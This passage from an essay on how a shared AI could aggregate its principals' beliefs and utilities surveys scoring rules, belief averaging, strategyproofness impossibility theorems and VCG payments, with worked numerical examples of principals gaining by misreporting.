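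In the second case the beliefs are closer together. Alice is 75% sure of red, and Bob is 45% sure. If both report honestly, the robot splits a red cake and gives a green one to Bob, so Alice expects 15 and Bob 25.5. Alice has again wasted most of her points. Her 75 on red are far more than she needs to get half of a red cake but too few to get all of it, and her 25 on green are just short of what she needs to get half of a green one.

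She can do better by understating her confidence that the cake is red, and better still by overstating it. A report of 70% gets her half the cake whatever its colour, which is worth 20. A report of 95% gets her all of a red cake and none of a green one, which is worth 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 to her and lowers Bob's expectation to 0.55 × 30 = 16.5. If Bob finds out, he can undo her gain with a small lie of his own, reporting 50% red instead of 45%. She would then need to report 100% to get a whole red cake, so their expectations return to 15 for her and 25.5 for him.

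A reported prior thus has a fixed total weight, and a strategic principal puts that weight where it will change a decision. How much she wants each change depends on her true beliefs, but the weight it requires depends on what the other principal reported. A lie can therefore leave her worse off if she guesses that report wrongly. In the first case, if Bob had reported 30% red, Alice's claim to be 50% sure would have got her half of either cake, worth 20, when honesty would have got her 27.

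### Predictions that nobody tests

These examples end with one cake. If the AI goes on to make other decisions, a lie that wins the cake can also leave the liar with less weight in those decisions. In the first case, if Alice reports honestly and the cake is red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's becomes nine to one. If she reports 50% instead, it becomes five to one. In the second case, if she pretends to be 95% sure and the cake is green, she is left with one eleventh of Bob's weight, compared with nearly half if she had been honest.

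This penalty applies only to predictions about things the AI later observes. A prior also covers how actions would turn out, and the AI takes only some of those actions. In the four-option example from the previous section, Alice could report all her utilities truthfully and still defeat the compromise, b, by exaggerating the risk that it will fail. Suppose she says b has a 30% risk of leading to d, which is worth 0.1 to her. Her expected utility from b falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and b's total falls from 1.3 to 1.15, so a wins with 1.2. The AI then never tries b, so it never observes evidence against her prediction.

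Researchers who study forecasts for decision-makers face the same difficulty. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that in some earlier models the decision-maker observes a decision's outcome only after taking that decision, which makes it harder to reward forecasters properly. The rule works best against false predictions about events that the AI will observe whatever it does, such as the colour of the cake.

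### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose now that a principal wants only to predict well enough to gain weight, and has no interest in any particular decision. Even then, the likelihood-updated rule does not always reward honesty. Let *b* be the true probability that Alice gives to red and *q* the one she reports. Her weight is multiplied by *q* if the cake is red and by 1 − *q* if it is green, so she expects it to be multiplied by

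*bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*).

The expected multiplier is linear in *q*, so the best report is always at one end of the range. With *b* = 0.7, an honest report gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, while claiming to be certain of red gives 0.70.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers found the same temptation to misreport in a model of experts who want to maximise their expected weight. In one of the schemes they analyse in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), each expert loses weight in proportion to the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one of two equally weighted experts thinks an event 49% likely and the other is certain of it, the first will report 0 and the second 1. Their true beliefs together clearly favour the event, but their reports are tied. Roughgarden and Schrijvers had in mind sites such as FiveThirtyEight, which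 rated election pollsters largely by this kind of error.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the report and the outcome. It is proper if no other report scores higher in expectation than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores lower in expectation. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that a rule for updating weights gives such experts a reason to be honest exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule. The likelihood-updated rule's multiplier is the reported probability itself, which is not a proper scoring rule. A later section covers updates redesigned to meet this condition.

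Two common scoring rules are strictly proper:

- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability reported for what happened. Its expected value is *b* ln *q* + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope of this expression is *b*/*q* − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *b*. With *b* = 0.7, honesty scores −0.611 and a report of 80% scores −0.639. Claiming certainty has an expected score of minus infinity.
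- The Brier score is twice the probability reported for what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. With *b* = 0.7, honesty scores 0.58 and claimed certainty 0.40. The squares are what make the difference, because they penalise reports that put everything on one outcome.

Boutilier describes a geometry common to all proper scoring rules. If the expected score is plotted against the forecaster's true belief, each possible report gives a straight line, because the expected score is linear in the probabilities. Under a proper rule, the line for each report is the highest at the belief that matches it. An honest forecaster's expected score therefore follows the upper edge of the lines, which is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper rule if each report is scored along the line that touches the curve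 at that point. When the score is the reported probability, the upper edge is a V made of the lines for "certainly red" and "certainly green". Honest reports between these two fall below the V, except at 50%, where the report meets its point.

### When the logarithm matters

Under the likelihood-updated rule, a principal's weight is a product of the probabilities they reported, so its logarithm is a sum of logarithmic scores. Over many observations, this can make honest reporting the better policy.

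Suppose the robot will find ten cakes, Alice thinks each is independently 70% likely to be red, and she makes one report covering all ten. If she claims that every cake is certain to be red, there is a 97% chance that at least one is green and she permanently loses all her weight. Lying still gives her a higher expected weight than honesty, because it multiplies her weight by 0.7¹⁰ (about 0.028) on average, compared with 0.58¹⁰ (about 0.004) for an honest report. This higher average comes entirely from the 3% chance that all ten cakes are red.

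As the number of cakes grows, the logarithm of her weight, divided by that number, converges to her expected logarithmic score. So if she is right about the 70%, reporting it honestly will almost certainly leave her with more weight in the end than any other fixed report. This should matter to a principal whose most important decisions come after many observations and who wants to be reasonably sure of still having influence by then. A principal who cares mostly about the next decision has little reason to consider this long-run result.

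The same thing happens in betting markets. Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors (2012)* shows that wealth then moves from losers to winners exactly as Bayes' rule would move probability. If Alice and Bob were Kelly bettors with equal wealth and beliefs of 90% and 10%, the market price of a bet on red would be 0.5. Alice would stake 80% of her wealth on red, and after a red cake she would hold 90% of all the money, which is also her share of the weight under the likelihood-updated rule. In effect, the rule places Kelly bets for the principals using the beliefs they report. Those stakes suit a principal who wants their wealth to grow steadily, but one who wants the highest expected wealth would bet everything, and can get the AI to do so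 by claiming to be certain.

Small lies carry little penalty even over a long horizon. If 70% of the cakes are red and Bob reports 50%, then any report from Alice between 50% and about 85% eventually gives her almost all the weight. She can choose whichever figure in that range benefits her most along the way.

What a principal should report also depends on what the others have reported, since the AI's choice depends only on relative weights. Suppose Alice is 70% sure of red, Bob reports 90%, and she wants to maximise the expected ratio of her weight to his. Reporting honestly gives her 1.44 and claiming certainty of red gives her 0.78, but claiming certainty of green gives her 3, because Bob put only 10% on green. If she instead maximises the expected logarithm of that ratio, Bob's report only adds a term that she can't affect, and honesty is best again. Bayarri and Degroot (1989), in *Optimal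 Reporting of Predictions*, studied experts whose weights a decision-maker updates after seeing the outcome. They identified the only ways of valuing weight under which honesty is always optimal.

### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but those who also care how others will use the forecast may still have reason to misreport. For example, Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention the "wet bias" of some weather forecasters, who report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain.

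Boutilier analyses the problem using the example of a small-town mayor who must hold a ceremony in either the park or a banquet hall, and who asks a relative of the hall's owner to forecast the chance of rain. Suppose that the mayor will choose the hall if the chance is at least 40%, that the forecaster believes it is 30%, and that a booking is worth $50 to her. The mayor fines her $100 times the square of her error. On average, reporting *q* instead of her true belief *b* adds 100(*q* − *b*)² to the fine, so claiming 40% costs her an extra $1 and gains her $50. The fine would have to be 50 times as large to keep her honest, because any smooth scoring rule penalises small lies very lightly.

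Boutilier's remedy is to compensate the forecaster for what she loses by reporting honestly. If the mayor adds $50 whenever the ceremony takes place in the park, she no longer cares where it is held, and even a small fine is enough to keep her honest. In general, the payment plus the forecaster's own interest in the decision must add up to a proper scoring rule. But the mayor has to know how much the booking is worth to her. If he knows only roughly, he can't guarantee an honest report, though Boutilier derives limits on how far it will depart from her true belief.

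A shared AI is in a worse position than the mayor because it doesn't know its principals' utilities and has to ask for them along with their beliefs. Alice would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much she would lose by forecasting honestly. The likelihood-updated rule complicates this further because it rewards accurate predictions with influence over later decisions, and the value of that influence to Alice also depends on her utilities.

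### Averaging beliefs instead

The AI could also stop rewarding accurate predictions by averaging the principals' reported priors, using the average to evaluate every option for everyone, and keeping the weights fixed. In the cake example, it would always cut the cake in half, whatever Alice and Bob said about its colour. They could no longer bet on the colour, but neither could gain by lying about it. When the decision depends on beliefs, however, averaging gives the principals a new reason to lie.

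In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) isolate that reason by giving everyone the same goal. Two people jointly own a fund, which a planner divides between an asset that pays off in state 1 and another that pays off in state 2. Both owners value the fund's wealth by its logarithm. They know each other's beliefs, but the planner does not. The planner averages their reported probabilities of state 1 and invests that share of the fund in the first asset, which would be the best choice for an owner who believed the average.

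A person who believes the probability is *p* wants the average of the two reports to be *p*. If the other person reports *r*, the best reply is 2*p* − *r*, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if 2*p* − *r* falls outside that range. Each person tries to cancel out the other's influence, so the reports move apart until at least one reaches 0 or 1.

| True beliefs | Reports in equilibrium | Resulting average | Honest average |
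|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 100% and 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% and 45% | 100% and 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% and 60% | 100% and 20% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 40% and 20% | 80% and 0% | 40% | 30% |

In each row, the resulting average is the median of the two true beliefs and 50%. Someone who saw only the reports would think the two people disagreed far more than they do. For example, the two who both think state 1 is more likely than not, at 75% and 60%, give reports 80 points apart.

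With *n* people there are *n* − 1 fixed values, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on, and the result is the median of these and the true beliefs. Suppose four people put state 1 at 10% and a fifth puts it at 90%. The fixed values are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the median of all nine numbers is 20%. In equilibrium the four all report 0% and the fifth reports 100%, so the average report is 20%. The four would like a lower average, but they can't report less than 0%.

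Chambers and colleagues prove that these averages are also the prices in a parimutuel market, the system used at racetracks, in which the winners share the whole pool. Each person has the same sum to bet and tries to maximise expected winnings. Their report to the planner equals the share of that sum they would bet on each state. Here too, a reported prior works as a fixed budget, although nobody gains or loses weight for being right. They also characterise the aggregation rules that some game can achieve in equilibrium, which a later section discusses.

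With two states, the equilibrium is Pareto efficient, but with three or more it may not be. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which one person's probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the other's are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The honest average would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But since both support the second state, each can rely partly on the other's report to support it and put more probability on the state that only they consider possible. They report 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, so the average is 1/3 for every state. Both would have preferred the honest average, so misreporting leaves them worse off even though they share the same goal and agree about the second state.

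In an actual market, nobody has to report a belief. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, let people trade securities that pay $1 if an event occurs, and treat the price as the group's probability. If the traders have constant risk aversion, the price is a normalised geometric mean of their beliefs, with more weight on those who are more willing to take risks. If two equally risk-averse traders believe the probability is 75% and 45%, the group's probability is about 61%. Traders have a reason to act on their true beliefs because trading as if they believed something else would cost them money. But Pennock and Wellman assume that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whatever happens, which sets aside the problem of state-dependent utility. They also assume that traders take prices as given. That is reasonable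 in a large market, but if only two states share an AI, each will know that its own trades move the price.

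## The view that honest reporting cannot be combined with efficiency

Under almost every rule described so far, some principal can gain by lying. Perhaps nobody has found the right rule yet. A more pessimistic view is that an efficient rule that never rewards lying must put one principal in charge. A series of theorems supports this view. The first, in the 1970s, were about elections, and the series now covers principals who report both beliefs and utilities.

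### Rankings and dictators

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the first theorem. It concerns rules that ask everyone to rank the options and then pick one without using chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it precisely. At least one of the following is true of any such rule:

- Someone can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.
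- One fixed person always gets their favourite among the options that could win.
- No more than two options could ever win.

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, since voting for the one you like less can't help you. With three or more possible winners, only dictatorship is strategyproof. According to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem*, Gibbard's original result also covers systems in which voters grade the options instead of ranking them.

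A few more kinds of rule are strategyproof if the outcome can depend on chance. One of Gibbard's examples is to draw one person's ballot from a hat and choose the option at the top of it. Another is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody can gain by lying in either case. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a random mixture of unilateral rules, under which only one person's ballot counts, and duple rules, under which only two fixed options can win. The theorem for rules without chance follows, because such a rule gives every option a probability of 0 or 1. All the parts of the mixture must therefore always agree, so the rule is itself unilateral or duple.

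A duple rule gives an inefficient result whenever everyone prefers some third option to the two it can choose between. If the AI must never choose an option when everyone prefers another one, and there are at least three options, the only strategyproof rules left are random dictatorships, in which a lottery with fixed chances selects one person and that person's favourite option wins.

### Why the compromise gets no chance

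Alice and Bob's options from the earlier example show why only random dictatorship remains. If we leave out d, which neither wants, Alice ranks the options a, b, c and Bob ranks them c, b, a. Suppose a strategyproof rule gave b, the compromise, a 10% chance of winning and a and c 45% each. Suppose also that the rule is unanimous, meaning that an option is certain to win if everyone ranks it first.

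If Alice swaps two neighbouring options in her ranking, only the chances of those two can change. Gibbard proves this as a lemma. If swapping b and c changed the chance of a, someone who cared about almost nothing except a would gain either by making the swap or by undoing it.

If Alice now moves b below c, option a keeps its 45%. Option b must now have no chance, because if Alice also swapped a and c, both principals would rank c first and c would win for certain, and that swap can't change b's chance. So c has 55%. If Bob then moves b below a, c stays at 55%.

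If Bob makes his move first, the same reasoning puts the chance of a at 55%, and Alice's move then leaves it there. They end up with the same pair of rankings in either order, so the chances of a and c would add up to 110%. The same contradiction arises for any positive chance of b, so a strategyproof and unanimous rule can't give b any chance.

This is inefficient when the compromise is good. With the utilities in the earlier table, a coin toss between a and c was worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob, while b was worth 0.6 and 0.7. Gibbard uses the same kind of case to show that efficiency requires a full dictator. Suppose a random dictatorship selects Alice with probability *r*, and everyone else's favourite is the option she likes least. On scales from 0 to 1, a compromise worth more than *r* to her and more than 1 − *r* to the others would be better for everyone. Such utilities are possible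 whenever *r* is strictly between 0 and 1, so a random dictatorship is always ex ante efficient only if one person is certain to be selected.

Gibbard's main theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, but the owners of an AI will often be indifferent about decisions that affect only one of them. Gibbard describes a version of dictatorship in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's equal favourites. This rule is strategyproof but is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, though it is still a dictatorship whenever the dictator has a single favourite. Random dictatorship is harder to adapt, as Brandl (2015) shows in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, because no extension of it to people with indifferences is both efficient and strategyproof.

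### Reporting utilities changes nothing

With at least three options, every strategyproof and unanimous rule is a random dictatorship, even if people report complete utility functions and the AI may use them in any way. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished 1980 paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Under these conditions, asking for utilities doesn't help the AI choose good compromises, although rankings alone don't contain enough information to distinguish them from bad ones.

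Gibbard's lemma about swaps no longer applies, because a change in one utility could now affect every option's chances. The proof instead starts with people who are nearly indifferent between two options. Suppose that a is Alice's favourite, c is Bob's favourite, and Bob values c at 1, a at 0.999 and every other option at 0.5 or less. Bob could get a for certain by claiming it as his favourite, since the rule is unanimous. An honest report must therefore be worth at least 0.999 to him, so the other options together can have at most a 0.2% chance. Dutta and colleagues then let the gap between 1 and 0.999 shrink to zero. They show that the chances of a and c approach the same fixed split whichever two options are the favourites, and that strategyproofness extends this split to all other utilities.

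They illustrate the drawback of random dictatorship with 1,000 people who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. A random dictatorship never selects that second choice, however much everyone likes it.

The proof assumes that utilities can be arbitrarily close together. If people's true utilities come only in steps of a fixed size, a strategyproof rule can give a compromise some chance. Dutta and colleagues construct such a rule for two people and three options. When the two people have opposite rankings and both value the middle option at 0.5 or more, that option can win with a probability of up to *η*/(1 + *η*), where *η* is the size of the steps. With steps of one eighth, the maximum is one in nine. As the steps get smaller, the chance falls to zero and any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship. The room for compromise is therefore small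 and depends on how finely people's true preferences vary, which the AI can't change by offering a coarser questionnaire.

### Beliefs and valuations together

These theorems assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, allow people to disagree about them. Each principal reports a prior over possible states, such as the colours of a cake, and a valuation of the outcomes. The AI then chooses an act, which specifies an outcome for each state. In the basic model, any assignment of outcomes to states is feasible, there are at least three outcomes, nobody is indifferent between any two acts, and nobody can make payments.

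The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't settle this case, because it assumes that people might rank the acts in any order, whereas expected-utility maximisers can have only some of those rankings. Other strategyproof rules could therefore exist, and some do, but they all share a severe limitation. Bahel and Sprumont's top selection lemma states that under any strategyproof and unanimous rule, the outcome in every state is some principal's favourite. The reported beliefs may affect whose favourite it is, but the reported valuations cannot.

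Suppose Alice values a at 1, b at 0.99 and c at 0, while Bob values c at 1, b at 0.99 and a at 0. No rule of this kind can choose b in any state, whatever Alice and Bob believe. In the cake example, the robot could never cut the cake in half, even if Alice and Bob each valued half the cake at 29.7 and the whole cake at 30.

The proof first shows that, for given beliefs, the rule can depend only on how people rank the outcomes. A rule that chose b when both people valued it at 0.99 would therefore also have to choose b when both valued it at 0.01, and one of them could then gain by lying. Bahel and Sprumont then prove a counterpart of Gibbard's lemma: if someone swaps two neighbouring outcomes in their ranking, the other outcomes still occur in the same states as before. This lets the argument that led to 110% be applied to sets of states. If the rule chose b in some state, the two orders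 of moves would require it to choose both a and c in that state.

### Three ways to assign the states

Every state goes to somebody. Bahel and Sprumont find exactly three building blocks for the rules the AI may use to decide who gets which state.

Under a constant assignment, the AI ignores beliefs and fixes in advance who decides in each state. For example, Alice decides what happens to a green cake and Bob decides what happens to a red one. This resembles a random dictatorship, except that the colour of the cake determines who decides, instead of a lottery.

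A bilaterally dictatorial assignment lets one principal choose from a fixed menu of sets of states and gives the remaining states to a second principal. For example, Alice might get whichever of two colours she reports as more likely, and Bob would get the other. She has no reason to lie, since a false report would give her the colour she thinks is less likely.

Under a bilaterally consensual assignment, two principals each start with a set of states and swap sets if each reports that the other's is more likely. Suppose Alice starts with green and Bob with red. With their original beliefs, Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, so they swap. Each then expects 27, the same as from the bet that made the likelihood-updated rule attractive.

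Under the likelihood-updated rule, Alice could raise her expected utility to 29 by claiming to be only 50% sure. The same lie gains her nothing under this rule, because the outcome depends only on which colour she says is likelier, not on how sure she claims to be. If she said red was the less likely colour, she would keep green and her expected utility would be 3. Whatever Bob reports, either Alice cannot influence which colour she gets, or she gets the likelier one by being honest.

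The table gives the expected utilities of Alice and Bob, in that order, if both report honestly.

| Rule | Alice 90% sure of red, Bob 10% | Both 60% sure of red |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: green to Alice, red to Bob | 3, 3 | 12, 18 |
| Bilaterally dictatorial: Alice takes the likelier colour | 27, 27 | 18, 12 |
| Bilaterally consensual: swap if both agree | 27, 27 | 12, 18 |
| Always cut the cake in half | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |

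If both think red is 60% likely, Bob won't swap it, so Alice expects 0.4 × 30 = 12 and Bob expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. Both would be better off with half a cake each, but the lemma rules that out. Tossing a coin to decide who starts with red would be fairer, but each would still expect only 15 before the toss.

Swaps help only when people disagree about which colour is likelier. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, Alice gains (1 − 2*π*)(1 − *v*) from a swap, where *π* is her probability for the states she starts with and *v* is how much she values Bob's favourite outcome. Bahel and Sprumont also calculate the average gain in a simple model where Alice's belief is a mixture of Bob's belief and its opposite. This average is zero when the beliefs are uncorrelated or positively correlated. Owners who have seen much of the same evidence will often agree about which state is likelier, and then this rule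 gives them no gain over the constant assignment.

With more states, the AI can divide them into groups in advance and use a different building block for each group. Bahel and Sprumont prove that every strategyproof and unanimous rule has this form. So the outcome in any one state depends on the preferences of at most two principals, however many there are.

Otherwise, an owner can gain by misreporting her beliefs, as an example with a third owner, Carol, shows. Alice thinks that three states have probabilities of 52%, 12% and 36%. The rule gives her the state she calls likeliest, gives Bob the next state in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, and gives Carol the remaining one. Suppose that Alice has the same favourite outcome as Bob and places no value on Carol's. If Alice is honest, she and Bob control states 1 and 2, and she gets her favourite with probability 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64. If she says that state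 3 is the likeliest, they control states 3 and 1, and the probability rises to 0.88.

### When the state changes what is possible

The basic model assumes that the same outcomes are available in every state. When they are not, beliefs become even less useful. Bahel and Sprumont give the example of a council choosing a site for an airport before it knows which sites are viable. In state 1 the viable sites are a, b and c, and in state 2 they are a, b and d. Alice ranks the sites d, b, a, c, and Bob's favourite is b. The rule lets Alice choose the site in whichever state she says is more likely. She thinks state 1 is more likely.

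If she reports this, she chooses b in state 1, where d isn't available, and Bob chooses b in state 2. If she instead says that state 2 is likelier, she gets d in state 2, and Bob still chooses b in state 1. The lie therefore replaces b with d, which she prefers, in state 2 without changing the outcome in state 1.

Bahel and Sprumont prove that a strategyproof and unanimous rule can use beliefs to assign only those states that offer identical sets of outcomes. The bet on the cake meets this condition because the colour doesn't affect how the robot can divide it. But if every state offers a different set of outcomes, the AI must ignore beliefs. This is a serious restriction because what a shared AI observes often matters by changing what it can achieve.

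Even in the basic model, a strategyproof and unanimous rule cannot be ex ante efficient unless one principal is a dictator. Suppose there is no dictator, some principals like a best, the others like c best, and everyone values b at almost 1. For some way of dividing the principals between a and c, the rule must choose a in some states and c in the rest. If b is good enough, everyone would rather have b for certain. For example, if Alice and Bob each valued half a cake at 29, both would prefer splitting the cake even to the bet worth 27.

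A later section discusses whether ex ante efficiency is desirable when people disagree about the facts. But the objection that bets only seem to benefit both sides is weaker here, because the AI misses a compromise that would give everyone nearly what they want in every state.

### Honesty on average

Strategyproofness is a strict standard because it requires honesty to be best whatever the others report. Kikuchi and Koriyama replace it with Bayesian incentive compatibility and reach a similar conclusion. In their model, each principal's utility for each option is a random number between 0 and 1. Principals know their own utilities and the distribution from which everyone's are drawn. The distribution can include any correlations, as long as it allows every combination of utilities and spreads probability smoothly enough that exact ties almost never occur. They prove that, with at least two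 principals and at least two options, only dictatorial rules are both ex ante efficient and Bayesian incentive compatible.

"Ex ante" has a stronger meaning here than in the earlier theorems. Principals judge a rule before they know even their own utilities, by averaging over all the utilities they might have. Efficiency then requires the AI to favour principals when they have a lot at stake. This is why the theorem applies even to choices between two options, where majority voting is strategyproof.

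The proof has two steps. First, the principals' average utilities under all possible rules form a convex set, as they did for policies, so the efficient rules are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights. Second, unless one principal has all the weight, at least one has some weight but no more than half. That principal gains on average by reporting 1 for the best option and 0 for the worst, as described earlier, so honesty isn't an equilibrium.

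A simplified example shows how much utility principals can lose this way. Suppose that Alice and Bob always want different options. The option a principal wants is worth either 0.9 or 0.1 to them, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. The efficient rule with equal weights favours whoever has more at stake and tosses a coin if the stakes are equal. If both are honest, each gets 0.35 on average. But a principal with a stake of 0.1 can triple their expected utility, from 0.025 to 0.075, by claiming a stake of 0.9. If both always claim 0.9, the AI tosses a coin every time and each gets only 0.25 on average.

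No Bayesian incentive compatible rule can give both of them more than 0.25. Alice's utilities when she cares a lot are nine times her utilities when she cares a little, so by the earlier argument about 2*u* and *u*, she will report honestly only if she wins equally often in both cases. The same is true of Bob, and their chances of winning can't add up to more than 1.

Kikuchi and Koriyama add a corollary for two options. If no principal has more than half the total weight, reporting 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other is at least as good as any other report, whatever the other principals do, and sometimes better. When everyone reports this way, the weighted sum becomes a weighted vote.

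The theorem doesn't show how far the best honest rule falls short of efficiency, and Kikuchi and Koriyama don't answer that question. The gap can be smaller than the one between efficiency and voting. They cite a 2017 result by Kim that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule that uses people's rankings of gambles as well as of the options can achieve more total utility than any rule that uses only rankings of the options. A later section covers attempts to measure the loss, including a bound for AI training.

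### Combining probabilities alone

A different response is to separate the AI's beliefs from its goals. The principals would first agree on probabilities, and the AI would then use them to pursue the goals they had set. Dietrich and List (2023) show in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* that even the first step is open to manipulation.

Dietrich and List study rules that combine several people's probabilities into one set. Someone can manipulate such a rule if they disagree with the group's probability for some proposition and can move it towards their own by reporting false beliefs. Besides immunity to manipulation, Dietrich and List require only that the group adopt everyone's beliefs if everyone has the same ones, and that no single person's beliefs always become the group's. No rule meets all three requirements once the group needs probabilities for more than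 a single proposition and its negation.

The proof first shows that a rule immune to manipulation must set the group's probability for each proposition using only the individual probabilities for that proposition. If the rule must also respect unanimous agreement, a classic theorem implies that it is a weighted average. However, anyone with some but not all of the weight can manipulate the average by exaggerating, as the owners of the joint fund did earlier.

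With one proposition and an odd number of people, the group can adopt the median probability. If three owners put the chance of rain at 60%, 70% and 90%, the group adopts 70%, and the owner who said 90% can't raise this by reporting 100%. With more than two possibilities, the medians may not add up to 100%. If three owners are each certain that a cake will be a different colour, the median probability of every colour is zero.

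Dietrich and List suggest a partial solution for questions that break down into independent parts. The AI could take the median reported probability for each part and calculate everything else from those medians. Suppose the parts are whether the cake is red and whether it is large, and both medians are 50%, so the AI calculates a 25% chance that the cake is both. Nobody can move either median closer to their own belief by misreporting. But if Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 50% likely to be large, she puts the chance of both at 45%. If her belief about size is the median, she may be able to raise the AI's figure for a large red cake by exaggerating the chance that the cake is large.

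This theorem supports the pessimistic view less strongly than the others do, because it concerns opportunities to manipulate and not reasons to do so. For example, when the robot averaged beliefs about the colour of a cake that it was always going to split, Bob could change the average but had nothing to gain from it. Chambers and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that we can't predict how people will manipulate a rule without specifying the decision that depends on it. Dietrich and List themselves point out that a manipulator must know enough about the others' beliefs, be able to work out a useful lie, and be willing to tell it. These requirements protect a committee of colleagues better than they protect rival states with intelligence services.

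### What the theorems assume

These results are proofs, so the pessimistic view depends on how well their assumptions fit a shared AI. The first assumption is that principals can't make payments. Bahel and Sprumont justify it on the grounds that all citizens should have an equal say regardless of wealth, and that modern societies don't mix money with voting. That reasoning suits a public AI that serves citizens, but it is less convincing for firms or states, which routinely pay each other for concessions. The theorems therefore don't settle what such principals could achieve with payments.

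The range of possible preferences matters even more. The proofs repeatedly rely on what the rule would do if someone's preferences were different, including preferences that nobody may actually have. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers only cases in which some option beats every other in a majority vote (the Condorcet winner). With an odd number of voters, always choosing that option is then strategyproof. For example, if Carol's favourite is b, the compromise b beats both a and c and is chosen. But Brandt shows that the exception extends little further, because adding more cases in any sufficiently connected way leaves only random dictatorships. The exception also doesn't help two owners with opposite favourites, who have no third vote to break the tie.

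An AI may nevertheless know a lot about what its principals want. In the cake example, suppose it knows that each wants the cake for themselves and values half of it at more than half as much as the whole. It could then split the cake by default and offer two bets. In one, Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, and the other does the reverse. The AI carries out a bet only if both ask for it. Because of how they value half a cake, neither can prefer both bets to the split, and asking for a bet they don't want can only hurt them, so the rule is strategyproof. With the original beliefs it gives each principal 27, and if both are 60% sure of red it gives each of them 20.

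That is better than any row of the table above. It doesn't contradict the top selection lemma, because the rule isn't unanimous when people can have any preferences. It would split the cake even if both principals wanted Alice to have all of it. An AI that knows they won't both want this loses nothing by ignoring the possibility. Bahel and Sprumont describe a similar workaround, in which people vote between two fixed plans for each group of states.

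The rule is still not fully efficient. If Alice is 60% sure the cake is red and Bob is only 10% sure, Alice refuses the bet on red, because it is worth 18 to her and splitting the cake is worth 20. They therefore split it. Both would do better if a coin toss chose between two policies. Under the first, Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Under the second, Alice gets the cake if it is red and they split it if it is green. The coin toss is worth 22 to Alice and 22.5 to Bob. Knowing roughly what people want can therefore make the compromise work, but it doesn't make every improvement available.

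Bahel and Sprumont also assume that the AI can combine any outcome in one state with any outcome in another, which affects only the results about beliefs. The assumption fails in their example of a couple deciding whether to insure their house, because the couple can't choose to pay the premium only if there is a fire. Chambers and colleagues make the same point about moving wealth from one state to another, so the theorem doesn't cover their example of a jointly owned fund. It also doesn't cover an AI that must divide a fixed budget before it knows what will happen.

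The other assumption is that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state. Dropping it makes the model more realistic and strengthens the pessimists' case. If Alice might enjoy red cake more than green, her choices no longer reveal her beliefs, which is the problem of state-dependent utility discussed earlier. Bahel and Sprumont note that if all such preferences are possible, only constant assignments remain strategyproof and unanimous. The rule that let Alice and Bob swap colours honestly would no longer work.

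Finally, the theorems concern a single decision, but a shared AI will make many. Repetition doesn't help by itself, because Bahel and Sprumont show that their theorem also applies if the states are successive weeks and the probabilities are the importance each person gives to each week. A group that schedules six weekly meetings, with no weekday ruled out, must then hold every meeting on somebody's favourite day, even if another day would suit everyone almost as well.

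Efficiency is easier to achieve under the weaker standard of honesty. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite a theorem by Jackson and Sonnenschein showing that any ex ante efficient rule can be approximately achieved when principals face many independent copies of the same decision. The AI links the copies, so that a principal who claims to care a lot about one is less able to claim it about others. To do this, the AI must know how often the principals' preferences take each form, which strategyproof rules don't require. The preferences must also vary independently from one decision to the next, which would not be the case for two states with a lasting disagreement over a single issue.

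## The view that principals should pay money for influence

The impossibility theorems in the previous section assume that principals can't make payments. An AI that can charge for influence can get honest reports of utilities without giving one principal full control. The standard way to set the charges is the VCG mechanism, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who worked it out in papers of 1961, 1971 and 1973.

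### Paying for what others lose

Each principal reports what every option is worth to it in money. The AI then does three things:

1. It chooses the option with the highest total reported value.
2. For each principal, it works out which option it would have chosen if that principal had reported nothing.
3. It charges the principal the difference between what the others would have got from that option and what they get from the chosen one, going by the values they reported.

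If we read the utilities in the four-option example as sums of money, the AI chooses b, which has a total of 1.3. Without Alice, it would have chosen c, which is worth 1 to Bob, compared with 0.7 for b, so Alice pays 0.3. Without Bob, it would have chosen a, which is worth 1 to Alice, compared with 0.6 for b, so Bob pays 0.4. Each has a net gain of 0.3.

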